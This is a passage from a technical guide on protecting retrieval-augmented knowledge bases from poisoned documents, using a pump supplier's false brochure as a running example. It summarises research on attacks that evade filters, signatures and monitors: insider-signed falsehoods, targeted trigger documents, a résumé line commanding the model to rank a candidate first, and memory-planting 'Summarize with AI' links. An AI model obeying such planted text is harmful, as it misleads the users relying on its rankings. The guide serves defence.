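Suppose the 80 bar brochure entered the knowledge base last year, and other documents have since repeated its figure. The supplier now sends a corrected data sheet that lists 50 bar. If the verifier uses the knowledge base as its evidence, it will label the true figure "contradicted". Because the label doesn't show which figure is wrong, the operator should review both documents.

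A near-duplicate filter could reject the correction even earlier, because the new sheet differs from the old one by a single number. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of a store of facts shared by AI agents. A duplicate filter rejected 206 of 400 entries before the contradiction detector could compare them. The system detected only 98 of 200 contradictions, although the detector worked well on the entries that reached it.

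A new regulation may have no second source on the day it appears, so the correct label is "unknown". Rejecting all unknown claims would keep out the new information that a knowledge base exists to provide, but accepting them all would let in any invented certificate that nobody has written about. The best evidence in this case is the publisher's identity, so the operator has to check the source.

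Checking how well a new claim fits existing knowledge doesn't reliably catch poisoned entries. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (2026) tested this kind of filter on 122 poisoned entries. It rejected none of them at first, and only three after the researchers made three repairs. Every poisoned entry was about things the knowledge base already mentioned, compared with 53% of the true ones, so the filter scored familiar-sounding lies above true statements about something new.

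Language models have the most trouble with several copies of one false source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) measured how often four models accepted claims from false news reports.

| What the model received | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
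| Three versions in different words | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Three copies of a report contain no more evidence than one, but Llama 3.2 went from 6% to 71% when the copies carried the names of different outlets. Gemini Pro was less affected by identical copies, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings.

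The note about a shared source barely helped with the two smaller models. When given the note, Gemini Pro rejected every claim, including true ones about invented people, so it was treating the note as a warning instead of counting the sources.

An operator shouldn't leave this counting to the model. Software can first group documents by origin and pass the model one from each group. *AutoVerifier* (2026) describes a system that does part of this, by giving less weight to overlapping sources and checking whether a cited source supports the claim. Rewritten copies are still hard to match to the original, because they share few words with it and may not cite it.

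### Filters that run after retrieval

Many published defences against poisoning filter the passages retrieved for each question instead of checking documents before they enter the knowledge base. These filters can use the question and compare the passages with one another, but they add time to every answer and leave poisoned documents in the knowledge base.

*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a defence that groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes suspiciously tight groups. Poisoned passages about the same question often form such a group. In tests of a similar defence, *GuardRAG* (2026), all the poisoned passages fell into the same group in 862 of 900 cases. *TrustRAG* also found that a single poisoned passage is mixed in with the clean ones, so grouping gives little protection against one false document, such as a brochure.

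These filters can also remove too many legitimate documents. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on questions about fictional events, which a model can't answer from its training. With no attack, the filter removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. Questions about a company's own suppliers are similar, because the model probably has no source for the answer other than the retrieved documents.

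*MIRAGE* (2026) checks claims at this stage for support and contradiction among the retrieved passages, and gives the model only those that pass. If the evidence looks too unreliable, the model answers without it. That may be reasonable for a question about history, but it would be safer to give no answer to a question about a particular pump's pressure limit.

Some evidence suggests that, for private information, filtering before storage works better than filtering at reading time. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested this with facts that were absent from the model's training data. A system that filtered them before storage scored 96.6%, while one that filtered them when reading scored 80.2%.

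For coordinated attacks, however, retrieval provides information that isn't available earlier. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that looks for recently added groups of passages that very few different questions retrieve. It caught all of their attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% for the best admission filter. They expect it to work less well on popular subjects, so it could miss false documents about a pump that engineers ask about every day.

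## Source records, approval and quarantine

When no second source can confirm a document's claims, the operator has to rely on provenance, a record of where it came from, who approved it and whether it has changed.

### Four questions behind "trusted"

People who call a document trusted may be answering any of four questions.

| Question | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
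| Who sent it? | A valid digital signature | Whether someone else had the key |
| Has it changed? | A matching hash | Whether the original was correct |
| Who approved it? | An approval record | What the approver looked at |
| Is it true? | Independent sources | Whether those sources are right |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one digit of the brochure produces a different hash, so an operator who stored the hash in March can tell whether the file has changed since. This works only if the attacker can't edit the stored hash. The text extracted from the PDF needs its own hash, because it may change after a loader upgrade even if the PDF doesn't.

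The supplier signs a file by combining the file's hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this file. The operator still needs a reliable way to confirm that the public key belongs to the supplier.

An approval record states who accepted the document and when. Because documents can contain hidden text, it should also include the hash of the extracted text the reviewer read. The record should say what the reviewer checked, since "Compared the pressure limit with our test report" is much more useful than "approved".

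These answers can conflict. If the supplier mistypes 50 bar as 80, signs the brochure and gets a manager's approval, the brochure passes the first three tests but gives the wrong pressure limit. A scanned manual from a company that closed in 1998 may have no signature or original hash, yet give the correct limit.

### RAGShield and the insider

Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, applied signatures and hashes to knowledge bases for US government services. Each document carries a signed record with its hash, source, trust score, signing key and time. The trust score τ runs from 1.0 for sources such as the Federal Register down to 0.1 for unsigned documents, and the search software uses it to adjust the ranking:

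score = similarity × τ^α

With α = 1, the value used in the tests, a public comment with a similarity of 0.9 and a trust score of 0.3 gets a ranking score of 0.27. An agency publication with a similarity of 0.7 and a trust score of 0.8 gets 0.56, so it ranks higher.

Patil tested the system with 500 Wikipedia passages, 200 questions and 63 attack documents. The signature check alone stopped every attack by outsiders who had no signature or a forged one. Insiders with a valid key succeeded 8.0% of the time, and insiders who knew how the system worked and added fake supporting documents succeeded 11.0% of the time. Both rates were the same as with no defence.

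The check worked as designed, because a key holder had signed those documents. Trust scores could even help such an insider, since a false document signed with an official key outranks an accurate one from a less trusted source.

The full system also compared the vectors of new documents with those of official ones, and Patil reported that it stopped both kinds of insider. A revised version of the paper gives good reason to doubt the vector comparison. When Patil changed dollar amounts in real tax documents, the vectors barely changed (average cosine similarity 0.9996), and a vector-based test missed 81.6% of 430 such changes. The revised system instead extracts the figures and checks them against other sources.

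Insiders who edited documents already in the knowledge base succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full original system, because it checked documents only when they arrived. Patil suggests storing a hash of each document and later checking the document against it. This works only if people who can edit the documents have no access to the stored hashes.

Patil also offers a formula for how much partial signing helps against outsiders. If p is the share of documents with valid signatures, then:

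attack success rate ≤ (1 − p) × rate without the defence

By this formula, signing 90% of the documents would cut a 10% success rate to 1%. But the formula assumes that an attacker's chance of success is proportional to the unsigned share, and a single planted document can change an answer. A knowledge base that is 99% signed but still accepts unsigned uploads may be as exposed as before. Signing gives strong protection against outsiders only if the software rejects everything unsigned.

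### A hash list for building regulations

The simplest way to enforce approval is to keep a list of approved files and their hashes. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tested such a list on official guidance to the UK building regulations.

The knowledge base used LightRAG, an open-source system that stores a graph as well as passages. When LightRAG indexes a document, a language model picks out entities, such as "escape stair", and the relationships between them. It then writes a short description of each entity and relationship. LightRAG merges descriptions from different documents. When someone asks a question, the model receives both passages and graph descriptions.

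He wrote 150 questions about the guidance and planted up to five false passages for each. An attack counted as a success only if the answer gave the attacker's value, left out the correct one and wasn't a refusal. Passages aimed at ordinary text search succeeded for 33 questions, and passages aimed at the graph for 22.

The defence tests used the graph attack on 72 questions and left 78 alone, with three runs of each. He compared three defences:

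- The **hash list** pushes passages from unlisted files so far down the ranking that the model doesn't receive them.
- The **graph check** removes relationships that contradict a table of 145 official values.
- The **citation check** withholds an answer if a second model can't confirm each sentence from the cited evidence.

| Defence | Attack success | Refused, poisoned questions | Correct, poisoned questions | Correct, clean questions |
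| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Hash list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Hash list and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The last row has a perfect attack rate because the system refused most questions. The hash list alone was far more useful, although its results depended on its settings. In a separate test on a clean index, a variant that used a different part of the graph to look for unusual passages lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points.

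The list kept all planted passages from reaching the model. In one defended run, about 55 planted passages per question were still among the search candidates, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from a planted document.

Even so, five of the 216 answers to poisoned questions gave the attacker's value. In a later batch, He captured the full prompt three times for each of two questions where this had happened. The false claim was in the graph descriptions all six times and never in the passages. The filter checked the hash list only when somebody asked a question, and by then LightRAG had already written descriptions from the planted documents. Those descriptions don't record which documents they came from, so the filter couldn't remove them.

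He then tested the list with a genuine 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and 20 questions that depended on it.

| State of the amendment | Correct answers out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Absent from the knowledge base | 3 |
| In the knowledge base but not on the list | 17 |
| In the knowledge base and on the list | 16 |

The list did not keep the amendment's content from the model. The system answered just as well when the amendment was unlisted, whereas its score should have fallen to about 3 if the filter had excluded the amendment. The amendment had distinctive wording for 16 of the questions. When the amendment was unlisted, that wording still reached the model through graph descriptions for 14 of them, but never through passages. Text from a poisoned document can reach the model the same way.

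Therefore, He recommends enforcing the list before indexing. This would close the graph route, but questions about a new amendment would get poor answers until someone approved it. Approval has to be quick but still include a check on the sender. When He planted three fabricated amendment notices, all 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as the current rule.

### Letting a document in on a deadline

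Quarantine usually means keeping a document out of answers until the checks finish. If the checks are slow, even an urgent amendment has to wait. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a looser form of quarantine, in which users can find a new item in searches immediately, but only for a limited time unless it passes the checks.

1. **Admission.** After a quick first check, the software marks the item as *provisional* and sets a time limit, T. Provisional items compete in search on equal terms with trusted ones.
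2. **Verification.** The item must pass two sets of checks. One covers its source, including credentials and provenance, and the other covers its content. A good source can't make up for a failed content check, a rule that Xu and colleagues base partly on Patil's insider result.
3. **Promotion.** If the item passes both sets before the deadline, it becomes *trusted*.
4. **Expiry.** If the deadline comes first, the item becomes *hidden* and drops out of search.
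5. **Late approval.** A hidden item that later passes goes straight to trusted, so no item gets a second provisional period.
6. **Revocation.** If someone later finds that a trusted item is bad, it becomes *revoked* and drops out of search.

A separate timer handles expiry, because a backlog would keep unchecked items visible for longer if expiry had to wait in the same queue as the checks. In a simulation with a backlog of 50 times the deadline, items stayed visible for about the length of the deadline with a separate timer and about 50 times that long without one.

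The limit on how long an unchecked item can appear in search is:

exposure ≤ T + δ

δ is the time the search software takes to stop returning an expired item. In one test where the database filtered out hidden items, δ was up to 0.43 seconds in 95% of cases, so a one-second limit could mean more than 1.4 seconds in practice. A separate status store, checked for every search result, responds faster, but removing the hidden items can leave too few results.

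Xu and colleagues tested the method on 600 newsgroup posts with planted passages and a heavy backlog of checks. They counted how often searches returned a planted passage and took the median of five test sets. The checks were always correct, so the experiment measured only the effect of timing.

| Policy | Searches that returned planted text | When honest items first appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 49 | At once |
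| Check before showing | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Show at once, no deadline | 34 | At once |
| Show at once, one-second deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |

With no backlog, the third and fourth policies both gave a count of 3, because the checks finished before the deadline. Under the backlog, a 0.15-second deadline reduced the count to 1, and a two-second deadline raised it to 14. The operator can therefore choose how much exposure to accept in return for fresher answers.

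A short deadline can also make honest documents unavailable. In a parallel test on artificial data with the same backlog, all six honest items in each set expired before the checks reached them. Five came back before the test ended, typically after a gap of about five seconds. An attacker could cause such gaps on purpose by flooding the queue with junk.

A deadline also can't correct a wrong verdict. Xu and colleagues tested a real content detector that they had built for one type of attack. It caught 125 of 128 attacks of that type but only 4 of 64 attacks of another type, and it wrongly refused 65 of 320 harmless items. When they replayed its decisions, every planted item it had approved stayed searchable until the end of the test.

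Ordinary quarantine is the better choice for a pump manufacturer. The company doesn't need a supplier's brochure within 3 milliseconds, and a wrong pressure limit is dangerous. Provisional visibility makes more sense for a news feed or a stream of incident reports, where information loses value quickly and an occasional false item does little damage.

### What to record for removal

Some bad documents will pass every check. An engineer might report months later that the pump, rated for 80 bar in the brochure, failed at 50. To remove the brochure completely, the operator needs to know everything the system made from it.

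*Forget the Lineage* (2026), a paper on deleting the memories of AI agents, gives this set an exact definition. Every item has parents, the earlier items it came from, and its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. For a set Φ of items to remove, the lineage closure is:

Cl(Φ) = Φ ∪ {o : Anc(o) ∩ Φ ≠ ∅}

The closure of a set of items consists of the items themselves plus every item o that has at least one of them among its ancestors, Anc(o). Suppose the brochure produced one passage, and the passage produced a vector and part of a summary comparing pump suppliers. The system then used the summary to write an answer, which it cached. The brochure's closure includes the passage, the vector, the summary and the cached answer, even though the language model that wrote the answer never received the brochure itself.

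Software can compute the closure only if it recorded each item's parents when the item was created. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory, points out that a system that summarizes documents without keeping these links destroys the record needed to find what to delete later.

| What to record | Why it matters later |
| --- | --- |
| Original file and its hash | Investigators can see exactly what arrived |
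| Sender, signature and approver | Other documents from the same source may need checking |
| Ingestion batch | Other files may have arrived in the same attack |
| Extractor, version and settings | The error may have come from the extractor |
| Extracted text and its hash | Investigators can compare it with the page and search for it elsewhere |
| Chunk and vector identifiers | The software can find each stored passage |
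| Edition and effective date | The operator can tell which document replaces it |
| Parents of every summary, graph entry and cached answer | The software can find text derived from the document |

Knowing which extractor version processed a file may change the operator's whole response to an error. If the brochure correctly lists 50 bar but an old version of the extractor produced 80, the supplier did nothing wrong. The operator should then extract the file again and check every other file that went through the same version.

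The records also let the operator choose how much to remove. Xu and colleagues compared three options in a test, and each removed every poisoned item. When they removed everything from the same source, about 83% of the removed items were harmless. That fell to about 43% when they removed everything from the same batch, and to zero when they removed only the poisoned items. The last option is safe only if the operator knows which items are poisoned. If an attacker stole the supplier's key, everything signed with it since the theft is suspect.

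### Why deleting the file isn't enough

Deleting a PDF from a shared folder may leave its passages in the knowledge base, and deleting those passages may leave text that a model wrote from them. In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) measured the second problem using a graph built from the abstracts of 300 cancer research papers. Journals had retracted 61 of those papers.

Before any cleanup, 32.2% of test searches returned at least one item that the remaining papers no longer supported. The usual method, deleting only the facts extracted directly from the retracted papers, reduced this to 28.0%. Most of the contamination left was in summaries and connections the software had inferred.

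Choudhary's solution is to make the model record a "receipt" for each item it writes. The receipt lists alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient by itself. If either the brochure or a test report is enough to support a statement about the pump, the statement can stay when the operator removes the brochure. If the statement needs both, it must be removed too.

The model writes these receipts itself, so Choudhary checked them by removing the cited evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. Receipts for merged entities were right 68% of the time in one test and 85% in another. Receipts for whole summaries were right only about a third of the time, and the errors left in text that should have been removed. Asking for a separate receipt for each sentence raised accuracy to 100% and 88%.

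A cruder rule, deleting every item with any link to a removed paper, worked almost as well. It brought contaminated searches down to 0%, and the share of valid results found fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. This is probably the better rule for pressure limits, because it needs only a list of sources for each item and doesn't rely on the model's account of its own reasoning. The system can then write new summaries from the remaining documents. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a rule between the two, which counts each derived item's sources and separates items that depend only on the deleted material from those that also have other sources.

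An operator can also rebuild the whole index without the bad document. This keeps the document's text out of the new index if the rebuild doesn't reuse old summaries. However, a language model writes different descriptions each time. Choudhary built a graph twice from the same 300 abstracts, and the two versions differed in 29,475 items. Leaving out the retracted papers accounted for only 6,248 differences, so an operator can't tell what depended on those papers by comparing the old and new graphs.

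Many graph-based systems make removal difficult. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) reviewed the code of 17 open-source frameworks and found that only five let users delete a document. None came with a test showing that the index after a deletion matches one that never contained the document. Removing 1,140 of 11,402 documents from LightRAG took 3.7 hours and 2,187 calls to a language model, because the software had to rewrite every merged description the documents had contributed to.

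Allu's own system, Lightfoot, keeps a separate description for each passage and never merges them. The same deletion took 14 seconds and no model calls, and the remaining graph was identical to one built from the surviving documents. No system in the comparison retrieved a deleted passage afterwards, but Allu didn't check whether LightRAG's rewritten descriptions still contained deleted facts. He's results suggest that those descriptions are the place to look for them.

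Caches need to be cleared too. Lightfoot's deletion also removes saved extractions, vectors held in memory, log entries that cite the document and topic summaries that covered it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a system can complete its task while a deleted fact still influences the answer, so good performance after a deletion isn't evidence that the deletion worked.

For the 80 bar brochure, the operator could proceed as follows:

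1. Hide the brochure's passages from search immediately.
2. Use the parent records to find and hide everything derived from them.
3. Clear cached answers, prompts and extractions that contain any of this text.
4. Write new summaries and graph descriptions from the remaining documents.
5. Ask about the pump's pressure limit in several ways, and inspect the full prompts as well as the answers.
6. Add the brochure's hash to a permanent block list.

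The block list keeps the brochure from returning if the operator restores a backup that still contains it. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping such markers for as long as any copy exists. The operator may also want to keep the original file as evidence, unless the law requires its deletion.

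## Monitoring answers for drift from the evaluation criteria

An operator can remove a bad document only after somebody notices it. Monitoring the system's answers can reveal the problem before, for example, an engineer relies on the false brochure and a pump fails. The tone of an answer doesn't help identify errors, because He found that the building-regulations system stated wrong values as confidently as right ones.

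Suppose the pump manufacturer's system ranks suppliers on price (up to 40 points), delivery (up to 30) and certification (up to 30). *Drift* is a change in its recommendations that neither these criteria nor legitimate new evidence explains, while the model, prompt and retrieval settings stay the same. For one supplier's score:

drift = observed change − change justified by the criteria and verified evidence

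In the week that the false brochure enters the knowledge base, the supplier also cuts its prices, and a signed quotation confirms the cut.

| Criterion | Score before | Score after | Justified change | Drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 20 | 28 | 8 | 0 |
| Delivery | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Certification | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 83 | 8 | 20 |

A rival has 75 points. The price cut alone would have raised the supplier to 63 and left it in second place, but the extra 20 points for certification put it first.

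Drift can occur even when the ranking stays the same. If the rival's certificate expires and the system still gives the rival 30 points for it, the observed change is 0, the justified change is −30, and the drift is 30. A false document that was already in the knowledge base when monitoring began causes errors but no drift, so someone has to check the first set of answers against the criteria before using it as a baseline.

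Drift isn't proof of an attack either. An extractor that misreads "50 bar" as "80 bar" after an upgrade would produce it too.

### Separating the documents from other causes

An operator can find the cause of a change by comparing two versions of the system that differ in only one respect.

| Possible cause | What to compare |
| --- | --- |
| New documents | Old and new knowledge base, both with today's model and settings |
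| Model update | Old and new model, both with the old knowledge base |
| Retrieval settings | Old and new settings, both with the old knowledge base |
| Genuine news | The system's new ranking and one that a person works out from verified evidence |

The first comparison requires a frozen copy of the knowledge base from before the latest batch. It works even if the vendor has replaced the model and the old one is no longer available, because it uses the current model with both versions of the knowledge base.

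Genuine news is the hardest cause to distinguish from poisoning, because it also arrives in new documents. Comparing the knowledge bases shows that the documents changed the ranking, but not whether the change was justified, so someone has to verify the new evidence.

### Reference questions before and after each batch

Reference questions are a fixed set of questions that the operator asks again whenever the knowledge base changes:

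1. Write questions that cover the decisions people make with the system, such as "Rank our suppliers of 80 bar pumps on price, delivery and certification".
2. Work out the right answers from verified documents.
3. Add the new batch to a test copy of the knowledge base that users can't search.
4. Ask every question several times on the frozen copy and several times on the test copy.
5. Investigate any change larger than the normal variation between runs, and release the batch if verified evidence explains it.

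The repeated runs matter because a language model's answers to the same prompt vary. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* describes a study in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times in total. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews each returned the same list of brands less than 1% of the time, and in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. How often a brand appeared varied less than its position in the list.

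A system that ranks a fixed shortlist on stated criteria should vary much less than a chatbot asked for brands. The operator can measure the variation by running the questions twice with nothing changed. It also helps to track a share, such as how often a supplier comes first, instead of comparing single answers. If the true share is p, an estimate from m runs has a standard error of:

√(p(1 − p) / m)

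If a supplier comes first half the time, the standard error of that rate is 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 points with 100. A rise from 50% to 60% over 20 runs could easily be chance.

### How many questions are enough

Repeating a question makes its result more reliable but doesn't cover any new subjects. If poisoning affects a share q of the questions people ask, and the operator draws n test questions independently from that same population, the probability that at least one of them is affected is:

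1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of questions affected | 100 test questions | 1,000 test questions | 3,000 test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

If poisoning affects one question in 1,000, a test set of 1,000 questions has a 63% chance of including at least one affected question. The monitor can detect the poisoning only if the answer to that question changes. If the planted text changes the answer only half the time and the operator asks each question once, the chance of detection falls to 39%.

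Those figures are too optimistic for targeted poisoning. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), a paper that formally defines these attacks, describes planted documents that the system retrieves only for specific trigger questions. For example, an attacker might target questions about seawater pumps when all the reference questions are about freshwater pumps. The reference questions are then not a random sample of what people ask, and may have no chance of catching the attack, however many there are. Rai notes that AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on AI agents, worked with very little planted text and left the agent's behaviour on ordinary requests intact. An operator would therefore see good results on a general test set with or without such an attack.

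Basing some of the test questions on the incoming documents improves coverage. Software can generate questions that the passages in each new brochure would answer, then run them on both copies of the knowledge base. For example, a brochure that mentions seawater would lead to a question about seawater. Recent questions from real users also help, because they include subjects nobody thought of when writing the reference set. Either method can miss a trigger that depends on an unusual phrase.

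### The same question with and without a document

When an answer looks wrong, the operator can ask the same question repeatedly, with and without the suspect document. If a supplier comes first in 15 of 20 answers with its brochure and in 3 of 20 without it, the brochure is almost certainly responsible.

One way to leave a document out is to delete it from a copy of the knowledge base, which shows how the system would behave after a real removal. But another passage then moves up into the search results, and that passage may itself change the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) avoids this by saving the full prompt and masking text inside it, so that everything else stays the same.

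The program RAGCharacter starts from an answer that somebody has flagged. It first looks for the wrong answer's words in the retrieved passages, masks them and reruns the question. If the wrong answer persists, the program masks up to five passages one at a time, then sentences within the most influential passage, then shorter phrases. In a simple example, the system answers that Australia's capital is Sydney, and the program traces this to one planted sentence among three passages.

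Cui and Liu tested the method with five attacks and six models, using F1 to score how closely the characters it marked matched the planted ones. Average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one collection and from 0.69 to 0.96 on a noisier one. These scores are less relevant to supplier rankings than they look, because the marked text usually comes from the method's first step, which matches the words of the answer. That step suits questions with short factual answers, but a biased ranking may have no single phrase to match.

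One of the six models, GPT-5-mini, declined to answer in 88% to 97% of the poisoned cases, so a monitor should also track how often the system gives no answer.

Masking a single document can miss poisoning that is repeated in another. If two brochures make the same false claim, removing either one may change nothing, so the operator has to remove both together. An influential document can also be legitimate, since removing the only genuine certificate would change the ranking too.

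### Tracing a reported answer to its passages

Two systems search more widely for the passages behind a wrong answer. One is RAGForensics, presented in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It asks a language model whether each retrieved passage pushes towards the reported wrong answer. It removes those that do, retrieves replacements and repeats until it has enough harmless passages to fill the search results. In tests with three attacks on three collections, it wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of harmless passages and missed at most 3.2% of poisoned ones.

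A later system by much of the same team, RAGOrigin, doesn't rely on a model's opinion of each passage. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, describe four steps:

1. Rank the stored passages by how close they are to the question, and divide them into groups of five.
2. Give the model one group at a time and check whether it repeats the wrong answer. Stop when half of the groups tried so far have not produced it.
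3. Score each passage in those groups on its closeness to the question, on how well it predicts the question, and on how well it predicts the wrong answer.
4. Split the passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster, and flag the high-scoring one.

In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless passages and missed fewer than 1% of poisoned ones. It took about two seconds per reported answer on a server with eight GPUs. RAGForensics did much worse in the same tests on text planted to make the system refuse to answer. For one such attack, it missed 79% of the poisoned passages in one collection and 87% in another.

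RAGOrigin missed up to 80% of the poisoned passages, depending on the attack, when it was restricted to the first five passages. An operator who inspects only the sources of one bad answer may likewise miss other planted passages ranked just below those sources.

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin also include checks for wrong answers not caused by poisoning. With RAGForensics, the operator removes the suspect passages and asks again. If the wrong answer remains, poisoning isn't the cause. With RAGOrigin, the operator asks the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, its training is probably the cause. This check correctly identified 97% of a set of errors that occurred without poisoning. It wouldn't distinguish an attack from an outdated price list, since the error comes from a document in both cases.

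Tracing also depends on honest reports. A rival supplier could report a correct answer as wrong so that the operator deletes a good document. The RAGOrigin researchers recommend that a person check before anything is removed.

There is much less evidence on monitoring than on tracing. These experiments begin with an answer already known to be wrong, and they don't measure how long a poisoned batch would go unnoticed in a working system or how many false alarms a monitor would raise in a month. There is also no established method to copy. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, quotes practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor AI systems in use.

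### Tying each score to a criterion and a source

An operator can make drift easier to find by asking the model for a score on each criterion and the passage that supports it, rather than for a ranking. Ordinary software then adds up the scores.

| Criterion | Score | Cited passage | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | 28 | Signed quotation, page 1 | Accepted |
| Delivery | 25 | Last year's delivery log | Accepted |
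| Certification | 30 | Supplier's brochure, page 3 | Alert, because the certifier's register is the only accepted source |

The software can raise an alert when a passage doesn't contain the claimed fact, when the operator doesn't accept the source for that criterion, or when a score changes and the new citation comes from the latest batch. He recommends that answers about regulations name the edition and its effective date. The same rule would help with price lists.

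General praise such as "the leading supplier in its field" fits none of the three criteria, so it can't directly raise a score. It could still influence the model's judgment while the model cites a sound passage. Because a citation shows only that a passage supports the score, surprising scores still need testing with and without the suspect text to find out what caused them.

The operator can also count how often each source appears in the answers. Suppose a supplier's documents normally appear in 4% of answers about purchasing. In 500 such answers, the expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4 if the answers are independent. A count of 35 would rarely happen by chance, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a new product that many engineers are asking about.

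This alert works best for documents that appear in many answers, like the hubs that Habler and colleagues looked for in the index. A document aimed at one question about seawater pumps might appear in two answers a month and never trigger it.

### Ten résumés and one added sentence

Job applications provide some of the clearest evidence of how a few planted words can change a ranking. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two models a real advertisement for an IT support job and asked them to rank pools of ten synthetic résumés. The job required five years of experience. In one pool, all the candidates had five years. In another, half had five years and half had ten.

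The researchers then added one of two sentences to a résumé. One praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and the other told the model to rate the candidate above everyone else. Neither added a qualification. They ran 100 rounds for each setting, with the résumés in random order. The table shows how many places an injected résumé rose on average.

| Pool | Injected résumé | Sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
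| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 5 years | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal | 5 years | Command | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Mixed | 5 years | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 5 years | Command | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Mixed | 10 years | Praise | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Mixed | 10 years | Command | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The average position among ten candidates is 5.5, so a candidate who moves to first place gains 4.5 places on average. With DeepSeek, a sentence of plain praise therefore had nearly the largest effect possible in the equal pool. If the less experienced candidates normally filled the bottom five places, they could gain at most 7 places on average. The command raised them by 6.5, which put them close to the top, ahead of people with twice their experience.

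The advantage faded as more candidates used the same sentence. With DeepSeek in the equal pool, injected résumés almost never moved up once they made up about 80% of the pool. With GPT-4o-mini, the command's advantage declined in the same way, while the praise had little effect no matter how many candidates used it.

Part of this decline is arithmetic, because two candidates can't both come first. If k of N equal candidates inject, and they take all of the top k places, then:

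- each injected candidate gains (N − k)/2 places on average
- each honest candidate loses k/2 places on average

| Candidates who inject, out of 10 | Largest average gain | Resulting average loss for the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | No others left |

If eight injected candidates had taken the top eight places, about two thirds of them would have moved up. The measured advantage fell further than that, so the injected sentence had evidently stopped working as a signal once nearly every candidate had it.

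A monitor that looks only for outliers can miss planted text when many suppliers use it. If one of ten suppliers plants a line of praise and jumps four places, the jump is easy to see. If five do it, each may gain two or three places and none stands out. If eight do it, the two honest suppliers could be the outliers, and the monitor might flag them instead. If all ten do it, the ranking may look normal even though every document contains planted text.

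A monitor therefore needs a fixed baseline as well as a comparison between suppliers. The operator can keep a set of verified documents with the promotional text removed and compare the current ranking with the one those documents produce.

For now, a hiring pool that contains an injected résumé probably usually contains only one. If about 1% of résumés contain injected text, as in the hireEZ collection, a random pool of ten has a 9% chance of containing exactly one injected résumé and a 0.4% chance of containing more. An injection also works best when it is the only one in the pool. Multiple injections could appear together much sooner among suppliers who copy one another's marketing.

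The experiment covered one job, two models that are no longer the latest, and experience as the only measure of quality. The effect in a supplier ranking could be much larger or smaller.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

Recommendations can also change even when every document in the knowledge base is sound. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were planting recommendations in AI assistants' memory, which saves facts and preferences from one conversation to the next.

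The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages or sent similar links by email. Clicking either one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in, which asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it may favour the company weeks later in a conversation about something else.

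Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links that passed through email. All 31 companies were real businesses, including one that sells security products, and some used free tools that generate the buttons. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole paragraphs of marketing copy.

The report counts attempts, not altered recommendations, and it doesn't estimate how many people received biased advice. Microsoft notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its own Copilot no longer behaved as earlier reports had described.

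Such a change is still drift by the definition used for the supplier ranking, because neither the criteria nor new evidence explains it. But an operator who runs reference questions from a clean test account would miss it, since the planted preference is in one buyer's saved memory. The with-and-without test also works here. The buyer asks for the ranking several times with memory on and several times with it off, then compares the results.

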